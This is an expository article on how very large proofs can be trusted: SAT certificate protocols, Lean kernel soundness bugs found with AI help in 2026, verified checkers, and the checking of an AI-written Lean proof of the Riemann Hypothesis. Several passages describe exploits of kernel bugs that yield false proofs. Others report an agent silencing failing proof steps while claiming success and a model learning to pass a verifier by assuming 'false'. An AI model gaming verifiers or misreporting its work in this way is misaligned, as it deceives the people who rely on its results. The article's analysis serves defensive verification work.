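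They tested it on 2,890 unsatisfiable formulas, the largest with 250 variables and 1,688 clauses, and it finished within an hour on all but 16. On the larger formulas, the verifier was about 1,000 times faster than tracecheck, an ordinary resolution checker, and received about a thousandth as much data. The prover took about 150 times as long as the solver picosat took to find the refutation.

ResCertify needs two provers that cannot communicate, or one whose answers to certain questions do not depend on earlier questions. A verifier can't confirm either condition, so the protocol guards against faulty software but not against a prover determined to cheat. The implementation also doesn't test whether the three polynomials have the right form. The method should extend to RUP steps, but it does not cover DRAT. Resolution lower bounds apply to the prover because it starts from a refutation,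 so it still can't handle large pigeonhole formulas, even though the verifier's work would be manageable.

### Succinct certificates

To produce a certificate that others can check later, the prover must fix its answers before the questions are chosen. Joe Kilian and Silvio Micali showed in the 1990s how to do this with a cryptographic hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. The prover writes out a probabilistically checkable proof, hashes its entries in pairs, and repeats this with the results until one fingerprint is left. It then uses that fingerprint to generate random-looking questions and publishes the entries that answer them.

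For a proof with a billion entries, each published entry needs about 30 further hashes, or roughly one kilobyte, to show that it matches the fingerprint. The certificate shows that a long proof passed the check, but unlike an ordinary proof, it relies on the assumption that nobody can find two pieces of data with the same fingerprint.

SNARKs (succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge) are modern descendants of this idea. They use many protocols, and their security depends on mathematical arguments that can contain mistakes. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) describes ArkLib, a Lean library that formalizes sum-check and several other protocols used in SNARKs.

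### Proofs that stay secret

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true and reveals almost nothing else. A company could use one to prove that its hardware design meets a specification without publishing a refutation that gives away the design. Zero-knowledge proofs need not be succinct, and ZKUNSAT, the best-known system for proving unsatisfiability, does not produce succinct ones.

Ning Luo and colleagues introduced ZKUNSAT in 2022. It represents each clause by a polynomial whose roots stand for the clause's literals. The prover commits to these polynomials, which fixes them without revealing them. The prover and verifier then check every resolution step using equations between the hidden polynomials. The protocol reveals the number of steps and the size of the largest clause to the verifier. Because the verifier takes part in every step, its running time grows with the length of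 the refutation, and the protocol leaves no certificate for others to check. *Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proof for PSPACE* (2025) applies the same check to quantified formulas.

Memory is the main obstacle. ZKUNSAT splits each step of a solver's proof into single resolutions and stores a commitment for every intermediate clause. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2026) instead groups the resolutions into chains of a fixed length k and stores only the last clause of each chain. With k = 16, a step with 20 resolutions becomes two chains, so the new method stores two clauses where ZKUNSAT would store 20. The method pads the second chain to 16 resolutions because its length would otherwise reveal something about the proof, and this raises the number of resolutions to check from 20 to 32.

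They tested 510 proofs for formulas from the 2002 SAT Competition, with 32 GB of memory for each program and a limit of 25,000 seconds, or almost seven hours:

| Chain length k | Verified | Out of memory | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ZKUNSAT) | 220 | 290 | 0 |
| 3 | 276 | 234 | 0 |
| 5 | 317 | 193 | 0 |
| 16 | 357 | 146 | 7 |
| 32 | 339 | 121 | 50 |

These times cover both programs, which run together throughout. Another system, ZK-ProVer, produces a certificate without interaction and needs much less verifier time and communication. But Karthikeyan and colleagues report that its prover can use ten times as much memory as ZKUNSAT.

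Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh built zkPi for Lean and presented it in *zkPi: Proving Lean Theorems in Zero-Knowledge* (2024). Its prover runs a type checker for Lean proof terms inside a SNARK, so the certificate is short and hides the proof. With a limit of 4.5 minutes per theorem, it succeeded for 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library but only 14.1% of those in mathlib, the main mathematical library. Each of these is a single library theorem, with a proof far smaller than the AI-written proofs that run to millions of lines.

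### Why large proofs remain out of reach

All of these methods replace simple operations with ones that take much more computation. An LRAT checker compares a few numbers to confirm a step, while ZKUNSAT does arithmetic on hidden polynomials, each with as many coefficients as the largest clause requires. Karthikeyan and colleagues' formula for the prover's peak memory gives about 23 kilobytes per stored clause in a typical run if the largest clause has 50 literals. At that rate, a million clauses need 23 GB and a billion need 23 TB. Chains reduce the number of stored clauses, but 146 proofs of the 2002 formulas still ran out of memory at k = 16, even though those formulas are small by current standards.

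Proving time is a problem even without secrecy. If ResCertify's factor of 150 applied to Szeider's 58.7 GB certificate, which CaDiCaL took about five hours to produce, the prover would need about a month, and it would have to answer a new set of questions for each verifier. A succinct certificate with the same overhead would work for every verifier, but about 1,000 people would have to use it in place of cake_lpr's 43-minute check before it saved any computing time overall.

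## How far the checker itself can be trusted

A checker is a program, so it can have bugs, and a single bug may make it accept a false statement. The traditional safeguard is to keep the checker small. A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion if it produces complete proofs that a small, independent program can check. People can then inspect the small program even if they can't understand the one that found the proof. The criterion is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who in the late 1960s designed Automath, one of the first languages for writing mathematics that a computer could check.

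HOL Light's kernel has only a few hundred lines of code. Lean's logic is more complicated, but nanoda, a full Lean checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, has under 5,000 lines. The proof that Alpöge announced is about 3,500 times as long. A programmer could read all of nanoda in a week or so, but might still overlook a missing check, because no line would look wrong.

For years, Lean's checkers had few known problems. Broekhoff (2025) quotes a statement that nobody had reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version. According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), this changed in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding bugs.

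### The bugs of July and August 2026

People usually discover a soundness bug in Lean through a proof of `False`, a proposition that should have no proof. Every statement follows from `False`, so one such proof means the kernel can't be relied on to reject false theorems until someone fixes the bug.

A Lean file can contain programs as well as proofs, and Lean runs these programs in the same process as the kernel. A malicious program can therefore make Lean accept a bad proof even if the kernel has no bugs. For files from untrusted sources, the Lean developers recommend a tool called comparator, which confirms that the file proves exactly the required statement and has a kernel check the exported proof separately.

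Between 22 July and 21 August, Lean's developers released fixes for five bugs that people had found with AI help. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) and *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describe the two July fixes, and *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes the three August fixes.

| Fix released | Kind of error | Found by | Effect on other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | no check for stray variables in one kind of definition | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | comparator unaffected |
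| 28 July | no check on some arguments in type definitions | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | comparator and the checker lean4lean affected, nanoda unaffected |
| 21 August | answers about equality that depended on the order of the questions | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | nanoda rejects the false proofs |
| 21 August | "no" instead of an error message when testing whether something is a proposition | Selsam, with internal models | nanoda affected, lean4lean probably unaffected |
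| 21 August | overflow of a counter in Lean's runtime | Selsam, with internal models | checkers that do not use Lean's runtime unaffected |

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists three more soundness fixes from the same weeks, one of them for a bug that also affected comparator. According to *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), only deliberately constructed input triggers the three bugs from August. They matter to people who check proofs from strangers, but not to those who only compile their own work.

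The bug fixed on 28 July became known through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture states that we eventually reach 1 from any positive integer if we repeatedly halve even numbers and replace each odd number n by 3n + 1. On 25 July, Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, produced with AI assistance, that the official kernel accepted. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the Lean team's account of what happened next. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The team pushed a fix an hour later, Breitner reviewed it, and new releases followed.

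The error was in the code for nested types, whose definitions use the new type inside another type, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates such a definition into a simpler one and checks the result. If an argument had no effect on the simpler definition, the translation dropped it, so the kernel never checked it. The Lean team describes this as a mistake in the program, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

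Selsam's equality bug came from a shortcut meant to avoid repeating work. The kernel's equality test is incomplete, so it sometimes fails to recognize that two expressions are equal. It might confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, but fail to confirm directly that a equals c. The kernel grouped expressions it had found equal, so after the first two tests it would also accept that a equals c. That result is correct, but the kernel would have rejected it if it had tested a and c first. A carefully built input could exploit this difference to obtain two rules that contradicted each other. The kernel now stores only the results of tests it has actually run.

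Selsam's third bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. *Lean 4.33.1* also reports that older versions of GMP, the arithmetic library Lean uses for large numbers, have bugs that can make Lean produce wrong results in rare cases. The official portable Linux version of Lean had used one of them. Relying on a fast library makes a kernel quicker, but its users have to trust the library as well.

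The same release limits the size of the numbers that the kernel computes to 128 MB by default, which still allows more than 300 million digits. Previously, a short proof could make the kernel compute a number that filled many gigabytes.

The security company Trail of Bits found another flaw, this one outside the kernel, while reviewing code with GPT-5.6. The compiled version of a substring function gave a different answer from its Lean definition. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* uses this contradiction to prove Fermat's Last Theorem with `native_decide`, the tactic that trusts compiled code. The command `#print axioms` shows the extra axiom that the tactic adds, so a careful reader would reject the proof. The Lean team merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch five days after the report.

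### Why two checkers can fail together

If two checkers each accept one bad proof in a thousand and their errors are independent, both will accept only one in a million. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, makes a similar argument about Lean's kernel, which people have written in several programming languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. This is reasonable for accidental errors, but someone who wants a bad proof accepted can look for a bug in each checker.

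Kumar's Collatz disproof passed both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda. Nanoda checked the argument that the official kernel skipped, but the disproof put an expression there that this version wrongly accepted because of an unrelated bug, which Jeremy Chen had recently reported. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested that both bugs were found in the same month because models strong enough to find them had just become available.

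Different programs can also share a bug. Lean4lean had the same gap as the official kernel because its author, Mario Carneiro, had ported that part from the official code. Nanoda, although a separate program in another language, accepted the false proof that relied on the faulty test for propositions.

A second checker still helps, since the disproof needed two different bugs and the current version of nanoda would have rejected it. Each additional checker makes deception harder, as long as users keep all of them up to date. The Lean Kernel Arena, a site that compares Lean checkers, now has 36 of them.

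Breitner calls the concern that an AI system would cheat in this way on its own theoretical. He has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to, only "publicity stunts" made to look that way. The exploits in the release notes fit his account, because they came from people testing Lean.

His observation covers only what people have noticed and reported, and a successful exploit might go unnoticed. AI agents can write such exploits, since one from OpenAI produced two different ones for the equality bug. Philipp also cites two cases of cruder cheating with other verifiers. In one, a coding agent used an assumption to silence failing proof steps and reported success. In the other, a model learned during training to pass the verifier by assuming "false". Neither exploited a bug, and in Lean `#print axioms` would normally reveal such an assumption. But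 a proof that exploits a kernel bug need not add any axiom to the list this command prints.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard suggests asking whether a proof "verified in Lean" exploits a flaw in Lean itself, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. His three other questions are whether the statement is right, whether the file compiles, and whether it proves exactly that statement.

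### Justifying every step

We can also try to show that one checker never accepts a false proof, instead of relying on several checkers to have different bugs. Carneiro has worked on this for years with lean4lean, a Lean checker written in Lean. Since Lean is also a language for proofs, he can state and prove theorems about the program in Lean itself. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) reports that the checker can check all of Mathlib and runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. The verification work also uncovered a soundness bug. But the proof was unfinished in the summer of 2026, so Breitner looked for a faster approach.

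His first idea was a checker that proves each of its steps correct as it runs. On 30 July, he asked Claude to build one from nanoda, with a small LCF-style core for set theory. Every Lean expression e stands for a set, written [e]. When the checker simplifies e to e′, it must also prove that [e] = [e′]. When it finds that e has type t, it must prove that [e] is an element of [t]. As in LCF, a bug outside the core could then not produce a false theorem.

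After a few weeks, this checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but Breitner abandoned it because it was too slow for practical use. It had to build and pass around long statements about sets and repeat work that an ordinary checker avoids.

For example, the expression `(fun n => n + 1) 4` applies the function "add 1" to the number 4, and a checker simplifies it to 4 + 1. In set theory, this step is valid only if 4 belongs to the function's domain. In the usual theory of types, 4's membership in the domain follows from the expression having a type, since the rule for applying functions requires it. The set-theoretic core established only that the result belonged to some set, which implies nothing about the domain, so the checker had to work out the types again before each such step. Breitner calls this extra work the "certification tax".

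The part of the project that survived is Lean-inductive-models, a tool that rebuilds complicated type definitions from a few basic ones and proves that the results follow the expected rules. It catches both of the OpenAI agent's exploits.

### A theorem about the whole checker

A verified checker avoids the certification tax because someone proves in advance that its method is correct for every input. This applies the idea behind proof by reflection to the kernel itself. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) presents con-leche as the first Lean kernel that is written in Lean and proven consistent. Claude models wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision at the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean.

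Con-leche's theorem is that every environment the checker accepts has a model in set theory. An environment is a collection of definitions, axioms and theorems. The model, which follows earlier work by Carneiro, assigns a set to each type and an element of that set to each term of the type. In Lean, propositions are types and their proofs are terms of those types. The model assigns a one-element set to a true proposition and the empty set to a false one. It would have to assign an element of the empty set to a proof of `False`, so con-leche cannot accept such a proof.

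The theorem rules out programming mistakes of the kind that affected the official kernel in July and August. It does not guarantee that con-leche accepts every valid proof, since a program that rejected everything would also satisfy it. In practice, con-leche accepts all of Mathlib. The theorem also does not guarantee that a statement in Lean means what its author intended.

On Mathlib, Con-leche executes 0.69 times as many instructions as the official kernel, and with eight threads it checks the library in about 100 seconds. Its shorter running time does not mean that it checks less, because its method was justified before the program ran.

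The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The set theory behind the model is consistent.
- The official kernel was right to accept the proof of con-leche's theorem.
- Lean's compiler and runtime execute the program correctly.

This proof relies on the official kernel, which has had recent bugs. A kernel bug would matter here only if this particular proof depended on it, and anyone can run the same proof through nanoda or another checker. The third assumption is harder to test from within Lean. Con-leche uses Lean's runtime, so an error like the counter overflow could affect it even though its algorithm is correct.

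### Compilers and machine code

To reduce the dependence on Lean's compiler, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool that turns Rust programs into Lean functions, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's checking algorithm. Compiler or runtime errors could let a false proof past both checkers only if Lean's tools and Rust's each had an error that affected that proof. De Moura considers it very unlikely that both sets of tools have the same bug.

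Trusting Con-ron also means assuming that Aeneas translates the program faithfully and that Rust's compiler ensures the program uses memory safely. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* explains that Aeneas relies on the compiler for memory safety and does not prove it. The two checkers also share an algorithm and a consistency proof, so neither protects against a mistake in the other's logical assumptions.

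Lean 4.35.0 includes both, along with nanoda and lean4lean. The command `lake check --paranoid` runs all four alongside the official kernel and a variant of it that stops when it detects certain kinds of memory corruption. In mid-October, de Moura expected lean4lean's verification to be complete within a few months. In early December, Breitner mentioned rumors that AI had finished the missing theory, but nobody had published it.

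The SAT checker cake_lpr goes further in one respect, because its correctness proof covers the machine code that the processor runs. Yong Kiam Tan, Marijn Heule and Magnus Myreen wrote it in CakeML, a language whose compiler has been proved correct in the proof assistant HOL4. The two proofs combine into one theorem, which states that any formula the machine code reports as unsatisfiable is unsatisfiable. Users don't have to trust the compiler, but they still have to trust HOL4, the mathematical description of the processor, and the way the program reads its files.

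LRAT and LPR certificates use much simpler rules than Lean, which makes it easier to prove their checkers correct. For Lean, the developers so far only hope to verify parts of the compiler.

### Checkers that AI agents build

An expert supervised Con-leche. In Philipp's project, published in November 2026, AI agents write every theory, proof and line of code. A person decides what to build and checks that each specification means what it should, but no human reviews the rest.

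For each certificate format, the agents first write a definition of correct checking in Isabelle/HOL, together with a simple checker and a proof that the checker is sound. For most formats, other agents then write a faster checker in Rust and verify it with Verus, a tool for proving Rust programs correct. The specification is frozen after review, and the environment blocks these agents from editing it, so they cannot make their task easier by changing what they have to prove.

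For the LRAT checker, the theorem also covers the input file. If the checker accepts, the bytes of the file describe an unsatisfiable formula, so a mistake in reading the file cannot lead to a verdict about the wrong formula. The checker is as fast as the fastest unverified checker on one thread and faster on eight.

Philipp also tested the project by introducing deliberate faults. An early version of the LRAT checker had a proof for its checking method but not for the code that prints the verdict. When someone swapped the program's two endings, Verus still accepted the program, even though it now printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. The proof now covers the choice of ending, but users must still trust the few lines that print the words. In a wider set of attacks, none got past the verified checkers, but the tools that supervise the agents had six flaws that let attacks through,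 which Philipp then fixed.

Verus depends on z3, a solver for formulas that mix logic with arithmetic and other theories, and z3 can be wrong. Philipp therefore extended z3 to write certificates and had the project's checkers confirm its answers. The checkers certified all 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages, including those from their own code. z3's certificates also have a checker that rests on an Isabelle proof and does not depend on Verus, so the certificates can be checked without relying on checkers that certified their own code.

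The project found soundness defects in five solvers and three existing proof checkers, including drat-trim. A defect in drat-trim matters when drat-trim gives the final verdict, but does no harm when drat-trim only adds hints for a verified checker.

Every component comes with a list of what users still have to trust, including Isabelle's kernel, two compilers, the part of Verus that translates Rust programs, and the human review of the specifications. The tools that protect the specifications run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed. These results come from the project's own tests, and other groups have not yet confirmed them.

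### The limit set by Gödel's second theorem

Better engineering can remove many of these assumptions, but not the assumption that some logic is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if a consistent system includes basic arithmetic and a computer can list its axioms, the system cannot prove its own consistency.

The theorem about con-leche has to assume that its set theory is consistent. If Lean could prove without further assumptions that con-leche never accepts a proof of `False`, and if con-leche accepts every valid Lean proof, then Lean would have proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, this is possible only if Lean is inconsistent.

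The assumption is stronger than ZFC, the usual axioms of mathematics. Bresolin and Mamino, in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, recall a result of Benjamin Werner and Carneiro that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when ZFC with infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals is. These cardinals are infinite sizes too large to be reached from smaller ones by the operations of ZFC, and ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove that even one exists. Bresolin and Mamino show that the two systems also prove the same statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers, so accepting all of Lean's theorems of this kind means accepting all those that follow from ZFC with these cardinals.

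Cake_lpr does not need to assume that the logic it checks is sound. It was verified in HOL4, which is much stronger than propositional logic and can prove that valid LRAT certificates exist only for unsatisfiable formulas. But someone who doubts HOL4's consistency needs a proof of it in another system, which must also be consistent.

Even if a system could prove its own consistency, the proof would be no reason to trust it, because an inconsistent system could prove the same thing.

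## AI-written proofs of millions of lines

In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson completed a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. The proof relied on extensive computer calculations, and human referees could not fully check it. Xataka recounts that after four years, twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* said they were 99% sure it was right. Hales concluded that only a machine could settle the matter. In January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to write out the whole proof in a formal language, which took until August 2014.

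Hales knew how his proof worked before he formalized it, whereas Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis only as Lean code. Several checkers accepted it the same day, but nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the whole argument.

### The Riemann Hypothesis in Lean

The zeta function encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes up to x stays about as close to its expected value as it can. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that thousands of published results assume the hypothesis.

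Alpöge's four-page note dates the search from 6 October to 16 November 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the note's first entry is a result OpenAI announced on 6 October. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), the breakthrough came on 15 November from combining several methods, and a generalized version followed a day later. This version covers Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, .... Mathematicians often use the name "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" for a claim about much broader families of functions. Alpöge has not proved that claim.

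The argument is based on the method Sergei Stepanov used to prove a similar hypothesis for curves over finite fields. Stepanov used polynomials with zeros of high multiplicity, such as x³, which has a zero of multiplicity 3 at 0. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros counted with multiplicity, so the higher the multiplicities, the fewer different points where it can be zero. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to multiplicity. Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of imitating it with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum of length X over the primes, the chain has about √X links.

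*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components. The hard components prove an upper bound on certain sums over primes. A zero with real part above 1/2 would eventually push one of these sums over the bound, so there is no such zero. The zeros lie symmetrically around the line with real part 1/2, so there are also none with real part below 1/2. Lean has also checked these last deductions separately, with the upper bound as an explicit assumption. Anyone who wants to understand the proof can therefore concentrate on where the bound comes from.

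Alpöge published 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Volunteers counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and almost no comments.

### Whether the statement is right

Eight days before the announcement, Buzzard published his four questions in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. He first asks whether the formal statement matches the informal one. One of his examples looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the definition because the statement is well formed, but no proof of it will compile because it is false.

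A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. Suppose someone formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem required a, b and c to be positive but accidentally also required c ≤ a. Then cⁿ is at most aⁿ, which is less than aⁿ + bⁿ, so the statement can be proved in a few lines. Every kernel would rightly accept that proof, but it would not prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

People have to find mistakes like these, and the amount of work depends on the length of the statement and the definitions behind it. The length of the proof doesn't affect this work, because the kernel checks the proof.

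Alpöge's final theorem states the Riemann Hypothesis using a definition that was already in Mathlib: if s is a zero of the zeta function other than −2, −4, −6 and so on, and s is not 1, then s has real part 1/2. The definition excludes 1 because the zeta function is infinite there, but functions in Lean must have a value everywhere. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before the proof, so Mathlib's version was not written to suit the proof. A reader has to check only this one-line definition and Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which experts in Lean and number theory had already examined.

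Other statements take far more reading. Just stating the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, currently requires over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, because Mathlib lacks some of the concepts. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups, including 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification, and its statement is in Tau Ceti, a library of AI-written Lean code. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of that library, and the definitions that matter take up about 5,600 of them.

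Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked Tau Ceti's definitions of the sporadic groups. He considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes. If the code defined the wrong group in place of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, the real Monster would be missing from the list, so the statement would be false and could have no valid proof. But a faulty definition that let extra groups onto the list would only make the statement easier to prove.

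Sometimes the formal statement is correct but expresses a different theorem from the paper's main one. Of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, Buzzard counts 290 with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality. Its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard still finds impressive.

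OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard has no reason to believe that the other papers would fail his tests. He objects to treating them as verified before anyone has run the tests. Papers without Lean code have less protection against errors, and three of them have already been retracted because of a sign error.

### Whether the code compiles

Buzzard's second question is harder to settle than it sounds, because a large proof can be too much for an ordinary computer to compile. When Anthropic asked him to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he downloaded 13 million lines of code and put them in a sandbox, since code from an AI system could in theory delete his files. His machine soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, so the company gave him temporary access to a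 machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory, where the proof compiled.

A person can check the one-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in a minute, but compiling the proof requires a computer that few mathematicians own. In practice, most people have to rely on someone else's report that such a proof compiles.

Many such reports agree in the case of the Riemann Hypothesis. In a joint statement published on 21 November, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities wrote that dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export file. Maier adds that one build, run in a sandbox without network access, also produced this file. A single module compiles slightly differently between builds, but the differences do not affect the proof.

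### Whether it proves that statement

Buzzard's third question is whether the code proves exactly the statement that people have checked. Reading the last line of the code is not enough to know what it proves, because a library of 17 million lines could easily contain a second definition of the zeta function, or notation that makes one statement look like another.

The tool comparator answers this by working from two files. The challenge file states the theorems and puts `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, where each proof should be. For the Riemann Hypothesis, it contains five theorems and imports only Mathlib. The solution file is the submitted proof. According to comparator's description on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the tool then does the following:

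1. It compiles the challenge and the solution separately in a sandbox and exports both.
2. It confirms that everything used in the challenge's statements has the same definition in the solution.
3. It confirms that the proofs use only permitted axioms.
4. It has the Lean kernel check the exported solution.

A person only has to read the challenge. For Alpöge's proof, the exported challenge is 351 MB, most of it from Mathlib, and the exported solution is 61.6 GB. A separate implementation of the comparison in con-leche also matched all five theorems.

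The result still depends on the sandbox, since a malicious proof might escape it and interfere with the tool. It also depends on the kernel, although with nanoda switched on, Reservoir requires only one of the two kernels to be correct. Comparator cannot detect a mistake in the challenge.

Lean users had discussed simpler versions of this idea a year earlier. Rute (2025) describes Elliot Glazer's suggestion to give every open problem its own file, so people could paste a claimed solution into Lean's online editor and see at once whether it compiles, changes the statement or adds axioms. Rute sympathized but thought this might suit only single-file solutions from people who could not run Lean themselves.

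### Whether it exploits a flaw in Lean

Buzzard's last question was pressing because people had found several bugs in Lean's kernel that summer. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded the following results by 22:05 UTC on the day of the announcement:

| Checker | What it checked | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | compiled files, one module at a time | finished about 18:17 UTC | accepted all 175,187 |
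| nanoda | full export | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads | accepted |
| con-leche | full export | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads | accepted |
| lean4lean | compiled files, one module at a time | finished about 21:55 UTC | accepted all 175,187 |
| Official kernel | full export | one thread | still running |

Lean4lean at first reached its step limit on five modules. All five use `decide +kernel`, which makes the kernel carry out a computation, and they passed once Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that come with Lean 4.36.0 declined to check the proof because it contains a kind of type definition that they do not support. A newer version of con-leche accepted it. The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

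Accounts of the remaining runs differ. The communities' joint statement lists the official kernel among the checkers that accepted the export. But Maier reports that by the following morning, neither the official kernel's runs on the full export nor the kernel stages of comparator's run on the main proof had produced a verdict. The communities may have relied on a run on another machine, but neither account explains the difference.

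The answer matters little, because the official kernel had already accepted every compiled module and two other kernels had accepted the export. A much shorter proof of the same theorems later passed all of comparator's steps. Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the chance of anything "fishy" was "approximately zero".

The communities declared "full confidence" about a day after the release. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* announces a bet that this kind of confidence will sooner or later prove mistaken. It predicts that within a year someone will publish an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator but has a flaw that experienced Lean programmers need at least 48 hours to find, which could be a subtly wrong statement or a bug in Lean. For the Riemann Hypothesis, a wrong statement is unlikely because people had examined the statement long before the proof existed.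 Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that by 1 December people had raised minor objections about terminology and technical points but had found no serious error.

### Length and checking time

In these runs, con-leche used at most 3.5 hours of processor time and nanoda at most 37, calculated as running time multiplied by the number of threads. Both checked the same file and reached the same verdict, but con-leche did about a tenth of the work. The choice of checker can therefore affect processor time as much as a tenfold change in the proof's length.

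Length is a better guide to checking time when the checker stays the same. Con-leche checks Mathlib's 2.5 million lines in about 100 seconds on eight threads. Alpöge's proof has seven times as many lines and took almost 16 times as much processor time, or a little over twice as much per line. Part of that difference may come from the machines and from idle threads, since Alpöge's proof was checked on 64 threads, which are rarely all fully busy.

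Compiling the code takes much longer than checking the result, because compiling runs all the tactics. IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* gives a compile time of 21 hours on a powerful Amazon cloud machine, more than 300 times con-leche's running time. Most people would have to download the 7.7 GB compressed export to avoid compiling. Unpacked, the export takes up about 3.5 kilobytes per line of source.

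The export is also about as large as Szeider's 58.7 GB SAT certificate, which cake_lpr checked in 43 minutes. Con-leche used at most five times as much processor time, although Lean's rules are far more complicated than LRAT's.

### The same theorems in 76,000 lines

The size of the original code was a poor guide to how long the proof has to be. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge himself described the Lean on X as "full of garbage". Volunteers started a project, rh-trim, to find out how much of the code was necessary, and found that the final argument makes up only 6.6% of it. The rest builds the tools that the argument needs, including established theories that Mathlib lacked. Deleting everything that the final theorems do not use would remove only about 8% of the code, and the volunteers never got the reduced version to compile.

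On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two new versions, which Claude had written under their direction. The more readable version has about 300,000 lines of code. The compact version has about 76,000 and is 229 times shorter than the original. Both prove the same five theorems. With a cached copy of Mathlib, the compact version compiles in one to two hours on a machine with 12 cores and 24 GB of memory.

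Sernau explained part of the method, which was to expand the definitions into one long, flat proof, simplify it, and then pack it back into definitions. This let him remove repetition across files, which deleting unused code cannot do. Some parts needed new mathematics. For example, he replaced everything that involved Vandiver's conjecture, a question about certain number systems, with a different argument.

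The official kernel, nanoda, con-leche and con-ron all accepted the rewrite, and comparator confirmed its statements. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, also obtained favorable results. The rewrite is separate evidence for the theorems, because a kernel bug that let the original pass would have to affect the new code too. It is not fully independent evidence, since Claude wrote both versions and the new one mostly follows the old argument.

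Anyone judging the mathematics by the first release would have overestimated its difficulty. Checkers can process repetition without much computation, so there is little reason to remove it from a machine-written proof unless people also need to read or maintain the code.

### Fifty million lines and more

De Moura cites a proof of the general Courtade–Kumar theorem that is over 50 million lines long, and proposals for mathematical libraries of more than a billion lines. He considers the current way of using external checkers unworkable at these sizes.

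A rough calculation suggests why. If everything grows in proportion to the number of lines, we get the following figures for con-leche on the same machine:

| Lines of Lean | Size of the export | Memory for con-leche | Time on 64 threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.4 million | 61.6 GB | 50 GB | 3 minutes |
| 50 million | 177 GB | 144 GB | 9 minutes |
| 1 billion | 3.5 TB | 2.9 TB | 3 hours |

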